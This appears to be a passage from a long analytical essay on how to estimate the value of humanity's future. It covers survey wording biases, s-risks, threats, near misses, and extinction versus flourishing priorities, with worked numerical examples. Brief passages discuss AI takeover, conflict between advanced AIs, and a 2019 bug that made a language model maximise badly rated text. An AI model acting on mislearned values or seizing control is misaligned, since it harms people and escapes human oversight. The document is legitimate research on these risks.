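AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows exactly which extremely bad outcomes its respondents had in mind, and some wrote in risks other than extinction. Soares's readers had trouble with the good end of the scale. One started filling in the table but gave up, unsure whether "value" meant value by the reader's own standards or by some average of what all humans would want on reflection. Bensinger answered that people should use their own conception of what is good. That makes the question answerable, but two answers can then differ because the respondents expect different events or because they value the same events differently.

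Wording can change estimates even when the categories are clear. Some researchers in the 2023 survey estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but researchers gave it a higher median (10% compared with 5%) and a higher mean (19.4% compared with 16.2%). AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Respondents also expected machines to outperform humans at all tasks by 2047 but to be able to take over all occupations only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

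Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect. One group in their study saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". This group's probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. AI Impacts replies that this effect has been found only once, and that someone who really believed in a one-in-a-million chance would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a good defence of a median of 5%, but it helps less with rare categories such as the worst dystopias, where the true answer may well be a tiny fraction of a percent and a respondent who thinks in whole percentages has to choose between 0% and 1%.

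Feedback would normally expose such errors. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but nobody will ever score a forecast about the next billion years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group whose median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate a year later. Three quarters of the group also gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy is a reason to trust their forecasts of next year's benchmarks, but we can't check whether it makes their forecasts about the fate of civilisation more reliable.

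Researchers sometimes get around the lack of feedback by having people predict what a panel will later say. These predictions can be scored, but they measure what people expect the panel to say, not how likely they think the outcome is. In one question from the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist could be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" and also be sure that those colleagues will be wrong. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its wording.

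The choice of respondents can affect the estimates more than anything else. *Thousands of AI Authors* reports that 38% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, about half the proportion in Epoch AI's group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event, using a question close to AI Impacts' extinction question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. Most people who attend a talk on existential risk already have some interest in it, and this group also answered two years later than the researchers.

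AI Impacts did more than most to avoid drawing mainly worried respondents. Its invitation didn't mention risk, it paid respondents $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, though only 15% of the people it contacted took part. Researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried people didn't drive the result, but it also suggests that little careful study of the question went into it. For the full range of good and bad futures, the detailed estimates come from a handful of people who know one another's work, so agreement among them would be even weaker evidence.

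Different ways of combining people's answers can give different shares, even when the answers are honest and careful. Suppose Ana thinks extinction has a 90% chance and a mostly-great future 10%, while Ben is sure of survival and also gives a mostly-great future 10%. Given survival, the chance of a mostly-great future is 100% for Ana and 10% for Ben, which averages to 55%. If we average their original probabilities first, extinction gets 45% and a mostly-great future 10%, so the chance given survival is 10/55, or 18%. The second method makes more sense if we want to know what to believe given survival, because survival would be evidence that Ben understood the world better than Ana. The 25% limit for AI researchers also uses the second method.

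### A better question

A better question would describe levels of value rather than changes, list extinction separately, and set the boundaries with numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Numbers like these make it easy to tell whether such an event has happened. But meeting either condition is enough, and a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so an outcome could count as catastrophic while doing little more damage than a hurricane.

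Here is a version for the long-term future:

1. How likely is it that, within 10,000 years, nothing intelligent from Earth will be left, neither humans nor anything they evolve into or build?
2. Suppose that doesn't happen. Imagine a very well-informed judge who shares your moral values and can see everything this civilisation ever does. Painless extinction is worth 0 to the judge, and a future so good that only one in 10,000 would be better is worth 1. Divide 100 points among futures worth more than 0.5 (the judge prefers them to a coin flip between 1 and 0), futures worth between 0.001 and 0.5, futures within 0.001 of zero, and futures worse than that.
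3. What is the average value of the futures in each group?
4. Imagine a hundred billion free and very happy people who live around one star and never go further. In which group does your judge put this future? How many of your 100 points went to futures much like it?

Suppose Ana gives extinction 20% and divides her points among the four groups of surviving futures as 10, 40, 40 and 10. Her share of survival without flourishing is 90%, and her overall chance of a mostly-great future is 80% × 10% = 8%. If her average values for the four groups are 0.8, 0.1, 0 and −0.3, the expected value given survival is 0.08 + 0.04 + 0 − 0.03 = 0.09. The second item gives the share, and the third lets us calculate the number that MacAskill estimates, so nobody has to guess one from the other.

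Ben also gives extinction 20%, but divides his points 40, 40, 10 and 10. His share without flourishing is only 60%, so he seems far more hopeful than Ana. Their answers to the last item explain the difference. Ana puts the happy people around one star in the near-worthless group, and she gave 30 points to futures like theirs. Ben also gave such futures 30 points, but he counts them as mostly-great. Moving those 30 points turns Ana's answer into Ben's. They may agree completely about what will happen and disagree only about what it is worth. If so, more evidence about AI or politics won't bring their numbers together.

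The wording still needs tests. AI Impacts had people talk aloud while answering its draft questions, and doing the same here would quickly show whether respondents can picture the judge. Half the respondents could see the groups in reverse order. Some could estimate the chance of a future worth more than 0.5, and others the chance of one worth 0.5 or less. With random assignment and enough people, the two averages should add up to about 100%, and any large gap would measure how much the wording matters. Asking the same people again a month later would show how much their answers drift when nothing relevant has changed. If Ana's 10 points become 25, a 15-point difference between her and another respondent means very little.

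## Estimating the share of surviving futures that are worse than extinction

Ana, the imagined respondent who divided 100 points among surviving futures, gave 10 points to futures worse than extinction and valued them at −0.3 on average, which lowers her expected value of survival by 0.03. Someone who gave them only 1 point but valued them at −3 on average would get the same reduction. The share and the average value need separate evidence, because the factors that could make such futures common mostly differ from those that could make them extremely bad.

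### How a future could become net-negative

The usual division of s-risks by cause (by-products, deliberate harm and nature) is a good place to start. Not every s-risk makes a future net-negative, and the causes differ in how likely they are to produce enough suffering to outweigh everything else.

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) gives several reasons why people who don't want anyone to suffer might cause suffering anyway. Causing suffering might make production cheaper, as it does on factory farms. (These farms are too small to be an s-risk, since Baumann's definition requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's.) Animals evolved to learn from pain, so future learning machines might also learn faster if something like pain punished their mistakes. A powerful AI might simulate huge numbers of minds to predict how people will behave, and those minds might suffer.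 People who enjoy violent games might one day play them with characters who can suffer.

DiGiovanni compares minds that do a civilisation's computing to slaves, whose owners mostly wanted their work rather than their suffering. If designers can easily build workers that hardly suffer, even slight concern for them would prevent most of the suffering, but if such workers are slower or more expensive, some owners won't use them. Similarly, removing the pain from a simulated history of life might make the simulation less accurate.

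Deliberate harm requires someone who wants others to suffer, or who gains from threatening to make them suffer. Baumann's examples of motives include sadism, hatred between groups and the wish for revenge. Revenge may be the greater worry because the wish for it is so common. DiGiovanni notes that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to reform them or deter others. Today every punishment ends when the prisoner dies, but a ruler who could copy minds and keep them running could continue punishing them after that. Sadism also tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so cruel people may be unusually good at gaining power.

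Baumann worries less about suffering that arises naturally, because nobody has seen signs of life beyond Earth and he knows of little reason to expect a vast new source of such suffering. DiGiovanni is more worried. The Milky Way may have billions of planets that could support life, and a civilisation able to help the animals on them might not do so because it is indifferent, busy or afraid of making things worse.

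But natural suffering can hardly make a future worse than extinction, because existing wild animals would suffer just as much if humanity died out as they would under a civilisation that ignored them. A civilisation makes things worse only if it spreads wildlife to new planets, which Baumann counts as a by-product. Even a tiny chance of this could add a lot of expected suffering. If wild animals' lives are bad on average, a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-like planets with them adds as much expected suffering as one more Earth, though it adds almost nothing to the share of futures that are net-negative.

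### The argument that the good outweighs the bad

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the most detailed argument that the future is good in expectation, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They began by projecting today's humans and animals into space, and found that the answer depended on how they weighted different species. The total was positive when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number. A human with 80 billion neurons counts as much as 100,000 insects with 800,000 neurons each by neuron count, but only as much as about 316 of them by square roots, which makes the insects' suffering dominate the total.

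They then made a more general argument, which has roughly these premises:

1. Nearly all the value and disvalue at stake is in futures where civilisation settles space, because those futures contain nearly all the beings.
2. Whoever is in charge will have powerful tools for getting what they want, and a considerable part of what they want will concern others.
3. What they want for others will partly match what we would want after careful reflection. Where it doesn't match, it will usually concern things we are indifferent to, rather than being the opposite of what we want.
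4. Minds designed to be as happy or as miserable as possible produce far more happiness or misery per unit of resources than minds designed to do a job.
5. Since more people want to create happiness than misery, deliberately created happiness will exceed deliberately created misery, and could also exceed suffering that arises as a by-product.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion is about expected value, and they say it doesn't require them to believe that most futures will be good. They think the fairly bad futures have a value close to zero because hardly anyone in them is trying to produce what we consider bad, while many people in the fairly good ones are trying to produce what we consider good. The argument could therefore hold even if most surviving futures were slightly net-negative.

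For the second premise, they rely partly on Christiano's claim that natural selection will favour patience rather than selfishness. They also cite the researcher Carl Shulman's point that altruists competing to settle space would be only slightly slower than rivals who care only about expansion. However, they report Brian Tomasik's doubts. He writes that "Human(e) values have only a mild degree of control in the present" and would be surprised if those values had much more in the far future.

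The third premise is the most important. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips has nothing against happy people. A mind could want countless things, and very few of them are the exact opposite of what we want. Like any counting argument, this one can mislead, because some processes may select a rare outcome far more often than its share of the possibilities suggests.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also draw evidence from human societies, which have many laws against hurting others and hardly any against helping them. If 5% of a population wants to torment some group and the other 95% objects, the law will probably stop many of the 5% from acting. But this protection disappears if the 5% govern their own territory or one of them becomes a dictator.

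### How much suffering the happy minds could offset

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the last two premises. Suppose a civilisation devotes 1% of its resources to making minds as happy as possible, one fortieth as much (0.025%) to making minds as miserable as possible, and the rest to other projects, whose workers suffer. Let 1 be the value of devoting everything to happiness, and assume that misery takes as many resources to produce as happiness and counts equally. The deliberate happiness and misery then have a net value of 0.01 − 0.00025 = 0.00975. The future is therefore better than extinction unless the workers suffer, per unit of resources, at least about 1% as much as the most miserable minds possible. If suffering gets ten times the weight of happiness, this threshold falls to about 0.08%.

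Nobody knows how much such workers would suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that owners could avoid most of the suffering while keeping most of the output, so even a little concern for the workers could prevent much of it. Farming is a discouraging precedent. They report that most people worldwide say they care about farm animals, yet meat consumption per person has risen for over 50 years. Someone in 1921 who correctly predicted a century of moral progress would probably not have predicted factory farms.

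Critics also object that happiness and suffering are not equally easy to create. DiGiovanni points out that a great future may need many conditions to hold at once, while a massive increase in suffering needs only a few. Many people consider a world of mindless bliss only moderately good, but a world of mindless agony about as bad as anything could be.

As an illustration, the average future in the five-factor product model achieves only about 3% of what is possible. If the same applies to the 1% of resources spent on happiness, the value they produce falls from 0.01 to about 0.0003. That is barely more than the 0.00025 of deliberate misery, so even slight suffering among the workers would make the total negative. This objection is strong for anyone who thinks a good life needs freedom, variety and truth as well as pleasure, but much weaker for someone who thinks bliss is enough.

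Another objection is that people who share our values could still cause enormous suffering. Most people approve of creating new lives, and would probably approve of filling the galaxy with them even if one life in a thousand were terrible. On a strongly suffering-focused view, a future shaped by benevolent people could therefore be among the worst. Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely accept this, claiming a positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by how well individuals fare, but not on strongly suffering-focused ones.

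### Whether later generations could correct the mistake

If settling space turned out to be terrible, wiser descendants might decide not to do it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this possibility adds only a little value. In their example, we are unsure whether careful reflection would lead us to a suffering-focused view or a more balanced one, and whether the people in charge will be good or indifferent. All four combinations are equally likely. The numbers are the values of settling space.

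| | Indifferent people in charge | Good people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

Good people who discovered that the suffering-focused view was right would stay home, which would change the −10 to 0. Indifferent people would go anyway, so the −100 would not change. The average would improve only from −3.75 to −1.25. DiGiovanni adds that once settlers had left for distant stars, even good people might find it very hard to coordinate a change of course.

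Our descendants could also reduce suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make "wild guesses" about how much. They guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains a great deal we would care about, and that future altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing what is bad in it. They also guess that people would spend 40 times as much on altruism as on deliberate harm. Of all the resources spent on either, about 5% would then go to relief on average and 2.5% to deliberate harm, so civilisation would prevent twice as much suffering as it caused.

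This result depends heavily on the ratio of 40 to 1. At 20 to 1, harm and relief are equal, and at 10 to 1 the harm is twice the relief. The calculation also leaves out suffering caused as a by-product, which could well be the most common kind. It is therefore a good reason to include rescue in an estimate, but only weak evidence that rescue would outweigh the harm.

The comparison also depends on whether someone else would eventually settle the same space. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this happening after human extinction, and that human settlement would cause more suffering than a given person thinks its benefits are worth. For that person, the human future is still better than extinction if the other settlers would do more than about 3.3 times as much net harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other civilisations to share fewer of our values, which makes such a difference more plausible.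 But humans are the only technological civilisation anyone has observed, so there is little evidence about whether others would be kinder or crueller.

### Whether pleasure costs as much to produce as pain

Even if far more people try to create happiness than misery, misery could dominate if it takes far fewer resources to produce. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* page credits Shulman with the terms "hedonium", for the universe's resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and "dolorium", for the same resources arranged to produce as much pain as possible.

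In a 2012 blog post, Shulman asked how much pleasure or pain a machine could produce per joule of energy if its designers optimised it for one or the other. He called the rate for pleasure H and the rate for pain D, and wrote that "by symmetry, my default expectation would be that H=D" (quoted in a reply by the philosopher Simon Knutsson, 2017).

Pain often seems stronger than pleasure, but this may be a result of how animals evolved. Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit Shulman with several explanations:

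- One injury can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal or mating can add nearly as much to them. Animals therefore evolved to avoid the worst events at almost any cost.
- Animals flee from pain and linger over pleasure. Painful events are therefore shorter, and have to be more intense to teach the same lesson.
- An animal that enjoyed eating forever would never do anything else, so pleasures fade. Pain needs less protection of this kind, because an animal can't easily learn to switch it off.

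Designers of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy any of this. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes and answers a stronger version of the argument. In this version, the best possible pleasure and the worst possible suffering should be equally intense, so we should expect them to matter equally.

If H equals D and happiness and misery matter equally, the total depends only on the resources used for each. When happiness gets 40 times the resources that misery gets, the total is 39/41, or about 95%, of what it would be if all those resources went to happiness. If the same resources produce ten times as much pain as happiness, the figure falls to about 73%, and if they produce 40 times as much, the total is zero. Giving pain more moral weight has the same effect as producing more of it with the same resources, and the two factors multiply.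 If the same resources produce four times as much pain as happiness and pain also gets ten times the weight, the happiness and the misery cancel.

Knutsson's main reply is that nobody has defined a unit of pleasure or pain. He asks whether a machine could produce as many units of fear per joule as units of pride, a question that can't be answered until someone defines the units. The smallest difference a person can notice has been proposed as a unit, but a machine could be full of barely noticeable differences without suffering terribly, so the unit that is easiest to count may not be the one that matters. Knutsson also points out that machines that take the same energy to run may not be equally hard to design, and misery machines might be much easier to invent.

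His objection about units is right, and it applies equally to anyone who claims that pain takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure. Setting H = D applies the principle of indifference, but having no reason to expect a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. An estimate should therefore use several ratios of H to D.

Knutsson also distinguishes the total amount of pain from its intensity. A machine optimised to produce the most total pain might create vast numbers of mildly unhappy minds rather than a few in agony. Someone who thinks nothing can make up for the worst agony could judge two futures with the same total very differently.

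### Threats

Values opposed to an altruist's may be rare among all the values a mind could have, but threats create a reason for others to act as if they held them. Someone who uses threats to get resources from an altruist has to threaten something the altruist considers terrible, so even a person with no interest in suffering could have a reason to prepare to cause it.

Suppose a civilisation would otherwise use everything in the best possible way, but people spend a share s of its resources on carrying out the worst threats they can. If bads get w times the weight of goods, and pleasure and pain cost the same to produce, the value of the future is

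(1 − s) − ws.

The future is worse than extinction when s is greater than 1/(1 + w).

| Resources spent on carrying out threats | Equal weights | Bads count 10 times | Bads count 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.899 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.45 | −4.05 |
| 10% | 0.80 | −0.10 | −9.10 |

If happiness and suffering have equal weight, using 1% of resources for threats lowers the future's value by only two percentage points, one for the happiness those resources would have produced and one for the suffering they produce instead. If suffering has 100 times the weight, the same 1% makes the whole future slightly worse than extinction. MacAskill gives bads a weight of around 4 to 10, after allowing for uncertainty between moral views, and the future would then still be worth between 0.89 and 0.95.

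That is reassuring only because the table assumes that everyone else uses their resources perfectly. If the other 99% of resources achieve only a tenth of what is possible, the future would be mediocre even without threats. Those resources would contribute 0.099, and the threats, at a weight of 10, would subtract 0.1, leaving a total just below zero. If most surviving futures are mediocre, much less deliberate harm than the table suggests can outweigh the good in them.

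Threats might still use far less than 1% of resources. Carrying one out takes resources and can't bring back the deal that the victim refused. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect few resources to go to such acts because they leave everyone worse off. DiGiovanni replies that wars also leave both sides worse off, but rational leaders still fight them, and that the same causes could lead to conflict between advanced AIs. For example, a threatener might commit in advance to carrying out a threat because it wrongly believes the victim will give in.

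Victims of threats can protect themselves by credibly committing never to give in, since nobody gains from threatening someone who won't respond. But if both sides make firm commitments without knowing that the other has done so, the threatener carries out the threat. The share of resources used to carry out threats depends mainly on how well powerful agents can see one another's commitments, and we can learn little about this from present societies.

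If altruists always give in to threats, nobody carries the threats out and no one suffers from them, but resources go to whoever was willing to make them. This turns good futures into mediocre ones without making any of them net-negative.

### Near misses

Opposing values could also arise by accident. Most goals an AI might have don't involve suffering, so an AI that completely fails to learn human values will probably be indifferent to it. An AI that has almost learned them would take suffering into account, and a remaining error in its values could have terrible results. DiGiovanni calls this a "near miss".

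A harmless near miss happened at OpenAI in 2019. Researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it learn to produce as much of that text as it could. A model that ignored the ratings would not have done this. A subtler near miss could occur if an AI cares about conscious minds but misunderstands happiness, and fills space with suffering minds that it classifies as happy. People could also make this mistake without AI.

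Whether near misses make it harmful to try for success depends on how common they are. Suppose extra care moves ten percentage points of probability away from total failure, which is worth 0. Nine points go to success, worth 1, and one goes to a near miss, worth −1. If good and bad outcomes are weighted equally, this raises expected value by 0.08. If bad outcomes count ten times as much, it lowers expected value by 0.01. But if only a tenth of a point goes to near misses and the rest to success, extra care raises expected value by 0.089 even at the tenfold weight.

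The best objection is that a near miss produces a future worse than extinction only if the mistake reverses a value or confuses suffering with something good. An AI that slightly undervalues friendship, or creates too little variety, also nearly succeeds, but its future might be mediocre or even mostly-great. Mistakes that reverse a value or confuse suffering with something good also have conspicuous effects, so tests may be more likely to reveal them than small errors of emphasis. Both points lower the probability of such a future, but they don't change how bad it would be.

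A total failure may also be harmful. An indifferent AI could run simulations full of suffering or use suffering workers, and it might be especially willing to start conflicts. Such a future would be worth less than 0, so replacing some total failures with near misses does less harm than the calculation above assumes. DiGiovanni concludes only that making AIs share human values doesn't reliably reduce s-risks, which seems right. Knutsson (2025) makes the more general point in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that measures against one kind of disaster may increase the risk of another.

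### Published guesses and a rough estimate

Few researchers have given a numerical probability for s-risks. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that they are very unlikely, and much less likely than human extinction, but warns that this is hard to know because fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing them. DiGiovanni says the same about the worst s-risks, and gives two reasons for thinking all s-risks improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents would have little reason to want suffering. Baumann doesn't rank his examples of causes by probability, and thinks that together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest coming from causes nobody has imagined. MacAskill expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad things.

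Other estimates concern futures worse than extinction rather than s-risks. Soares gave a weak dystopia a 1% chance, assuming that humanity never builds superintelligence. Anthis reached mostly negative totals by adding up arguments rather than counting futures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz used a range of −0.9 to 0.9 for the future's value in one of their models. If the values follow a bell curve centred on zero, half of all futures are worse than extinction, but this follows from the assumed range and isn't a forecast.

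These estimates are more compatible than they look. Someone can consistently think that s-risks are common because large populations contain a lot of suffering, that net-negative futures are less common because most of those populations are happy, and that the very worst futures are extremely rare.

A small calculation can estimate the share of surviving futures that are worse than extinction separately from how bad they are. The inputs are illustrative, like those for the tree of routes to a great future. For suffering caused as a by-product, suppose there is a 50% chance that powerless minds vastly outnumber the people in charge. If they do, suppose there is a 40% chance that their lives are bad by default, then a 40% chance that nobody improves them enough, and then a 50% chance that their suffering outweighs all the goods in the same future. Multiplying these gives 4% of surviving futures.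 Suppose deliberate harm, including threats and near misses, outweighs the goods in another 0.5%.

| Main cause | Share of surviving futures | Average value | Effect on expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-products | 4% | −0.02 | −0.0008 |
| Deliberate harm | 0.5% | −0.5 | −0.0025 |
| Total | 4.5% | −0.07 | −0.0033 |

Deliberate harm accounts for one in nine of the net-negative futures but about three quarters of the expected loss. The average of −0.02 for by-products depends on the assumption that minds designed for work suffer much less per unit of resources than minds designed to suffer. If that average is −0.2 instead, by-products cause about three quarters of the expected loss.

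The moral weight given to suffering affects both the share of surviving futures that are worse than extinction and the total loss from them. If suffering counts ten times as much, every future in the table becomes at least ten times as bad, because its suffering grows tenfold while its goods stay the same. Some futures that were better than extinction also become worse than it. For example, if the chance that the suffering outweighs the goods rises from 50% to 80%, the share of futures made worse than extinction by by-product suffering rises from 4% to 6.4%. In that case, the total loss grows at least tenfold, while the overall share of futures worse than extinction grows by about half.

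## Using the estimate to rank work on suffering, extinction and flourishing

An estimate of how common each kind of future is, and how much each is worth, can help people decide whether to work on preventing extinction, preventing futures worse than extinction, or turning mediocre futures into great ones.

### The surviving-flourishing formula

Forethought compares problems by multiplying Surviving (S), the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, by Flourishing (F), the expected value of the future if we avoid it:

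expected value ≈ S × F.

The formula leaves out catastrophes in later centuries, on the assumption that we can't change their probability now. They would lower the value of every option by the same proportion, so leaving them out doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so the expected value is 0.08. Removing the risk to survival would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Removing the shortfall in flourishing would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F by one percentage point adds only eight times as much as raising S by one point, but F can rise by 90 points and S by 20.

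The ratio between the two problems is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S). Forethought's range runs from 1.9, for someone who puts S at 0.65 and F at 0.5, to 9,801, for someone who puts S at 0.99 and F at 0.01. Forethought's own guess is about 100.

The ratio also depends on what counts as survival. Most of the 20% chance of not surviving in the example could come from AI takeovers that leave a worthless civilisation behind. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the EA Forum, MacAskill put the chance that this century makes the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth inevitable at 1% to 5%. If that chance is 3%, and the worthless AI civilisations count as survivors, S rises to 0.97, F falls to 0.082, and the ratio jumps from 36 to about 360, though only the definition of survival has changed. Someone deciding whether to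 work on AI takeover should therefore consider what the work would achieve, regardless of which of the two problems it belongs to.

A more serious limitation is that F is an average, so it doesn't show how many terrible futures there are to prevent. Forethought assumes that F is positive, meaning that survival is worth having, but its sign can depend on how much weight suffering gets.

### Splitting the average

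Here is an invented case with the average split into its parts.

| Outcome | Share of all futures | Share of surviving futures | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | – | 0 |
| Mostly-great | 4% | 5% | 0.8 |
| Mediocre | 68% | 85% | 0.05 |
| Net-negative | 8% | 10% | −0.1 |

The value of survival is 0.04 + 0.0425 − 0.01 = 0.0725. Suppose the −0.1 is pure suffering, the other futures contain hardly any, and we give suffering a weight of w. The value of survival becomes 0.0825 − 0.01w, which is positive as long as w is below 8.25, the break-even suffering weight. Above that weight, the average surviving future is worse than extinction.

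The next table shows the gain from moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another, in thousandths of the best feasible value.

| Change | Weight 1 | Weight 4 | Weight 7 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to the usual mix of surviving futures | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Net-negative to mediocre | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Mediocre to mostly-great | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

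Preventing a net-negative future beats improving a mediocre one when 0.05 + 0.1w exceeds 0.75, which happens when the weight w is above 7. Preventing extinction gains the least per point at every weight in the table, because most of the futures it saves are mediocre.

Both thresholds, 7 and 8.25, fall within MacAskill's range of about 4 to 10 for the weight of bads. At a weight of 4, improving mediocre futures gains the most, and preventing extinction is still good. At a weight of 10, preventing net-negative futures gains the most, and preventing extinction does harm unless it has other benefits. So two people who agree on every probability and choose weights in this range could still disagree about what to do and whether survival is good.

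Something like this may explain much of the disagreement between people who work on s-risks and people who work on extinction. In a public Q&A with Tobias Baumann on the EA Forum, one commenter wrote that most suffering-focused people they knew agreed with everyone else about the facts, including that a small chance of enormously good futures dominates the expected value on many moral views. There may also be no break-even weight. If Mogensen is right that no amount of wellbeing can make up for some depths of suffering, and the net-negative futures contain suffering that deep, then no finite weight describes how bad they are.

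The two thresholds respond to different parts of the estimate:

| Version of the case | Survival is good below | Preventing net-negative futures gains more above |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.25 | 7 |
| Net-negative futures half as common | 17 | 7 |
| Mostly-great futures half as common | 6.4 | 7 |
| Net-negative futures twice as bad | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Net-negative futures contain 0.1 of goods and 0.2 of bads | 4.6 | 4 |

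In the second and third rows, mediocre futures make up the rest. Changing the shares of the futures moves the first threshold but leaves the second at 7, because the gain from moving one point depends only on the difference in value between the two outcomes. The shares determine whether survival is good and how many points there are to move.

The last row shows how the simple calculation can mislead. The net-negative futures in that row are still worth −0.1 at equal weights, but a suffering weight applies to all the suffering in a future, not just to what remains after subtracting the goods, so both thresholds fall by more than 40%. Anyone estimating the value of bad futures should therefore record the goods and the bads separately.

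There are also far fewer net-negative futures than mediocre ones. Turning all 8 net-negative points into mediocre futures would gain 0.084 at a weight of 10, compared with 0.51 for turning all 68 mediocre points into mostly-great ones. The weight would have to exceed about 63 for eliminating net-negative futures to gain more. These totals matter for deciding how many people should eventually work on each problem, but the value of the next person or grant depends on the gain per point and how many points they can move.

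### Whether avoiding catastrophe is enough

Someone who follows Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome, wouldn't need most of these numbers. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue against the rule, which they first restate as the claim that, among the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near the best overall must also be near the best at reducing existential risk. They accept that this follows, with a few harmless assumptions, if futures are always either near-worthless or extremely good. They then find three reasons to believe that futures divide like this.

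Bostrom suggests that good civilisations might keep improving, so that any society able to achieve 1% of what is possible ends up achieving 90%. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that growing wealth would have this effect. If a million people each want to be the richest in the world, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who spend their fortunes on moral causes may also choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples.

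Another argument for Maxipok is that value might have a low upper limit, so that nearly every surviving civilisation gets close to it. But if badness has no similar limit and common-sense utopia is near the limit on value, the worst use of about 10²² star systems could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of such a future would then make survival bad in expectation, so a defender of Maxipok who relied on this argument could end up having to favour extinction.

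The last is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses. A civilisation would then either find that use or achieve almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi test this with a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best experience possible followed by nearly ten years that are neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years doesn't seem to think the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than the best moments of their life. They add that our sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the light, sound or weight itself, and pleasure may work similarly. But this evidence comes only from humans, so they remain undecided. Even if the claim is true, a future divided between several groups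 could still have an intermediate value.

A defender of Maxipok could instead argue that only extinction has permanent effects, because the effects of even world wars and dictatorships eventually fade. This would support a narrower rule: maximise the chance that some civilisation from Earth survives. People following it would have little reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the AI's civilisation would survive. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that only extinction has permanent effects. AI systems might preserve one set of values or institutions, and star systems may be so hard to conquer that whoever settles them first keeps them. They think such a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

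They would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They suggest, for example, requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically and temporarily banning claims to resources in space.

Critics reply that Maxipok was only a rule of thumb, and that finding exceptions to it doesn't show that people would do better with another rule. Maxipok also has a practical advantage, because rival governments can agree not to end the world more easily than they can agree on which values should shape it. And if thousands of groups divide up space, changing a few groups will hardly affect the average.

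In the critics' weaker version of the claim about futures, most lock-ins that rule out the best futures destroy over 90% of the value and so count as existential catastrophes. This fits the invented case, where the average mediocre future is worth about 6% as much as the average mostly-great one. But if mediocre futures are catastrophes, someone following Maxipok should try to turn them into great ones, which is much of what MacAskill and Assadi want.

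The weaker version of maxipok counts both mediocre and net-negative futures as catastrophes, so it assigns no value to turning a net-negative future into a mediocre one. In the invented case, that change is the most valuable per point for anyone who gives suffering a weight above 7. Maxipok may be a reasonable rule for choosing between extinction and a good future, but it is a poor one for s-risks.

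### Which shape favours which priority

*S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, by the EA Forum user OscarD, draws three possible distributions of the future's value and matches each with a priority:

- If very bad futures have a significant probability, making them rarer or less bad is very valuable, whatever the balance between extinction and good futures.
- If bad futures are very unlikely but good ones range from decent to astronomically good, moving probability from decent to astronomically good can be worth even more than preventing extinction.
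- If extinction and a moderately good future are both likely, and anything much better or worse is almost impossible, preventing extinction is the priority.

The invented case looks most like the second distribution when goods and bads have equal weight. When bads weigh 10 times as much as goods, it looks most like the first, because its net-negative futures average −1, which is further from zero than the average for its mostly-great futures. People who disagree about the shape of the distribution may therefore be disagreeing about moral weights.

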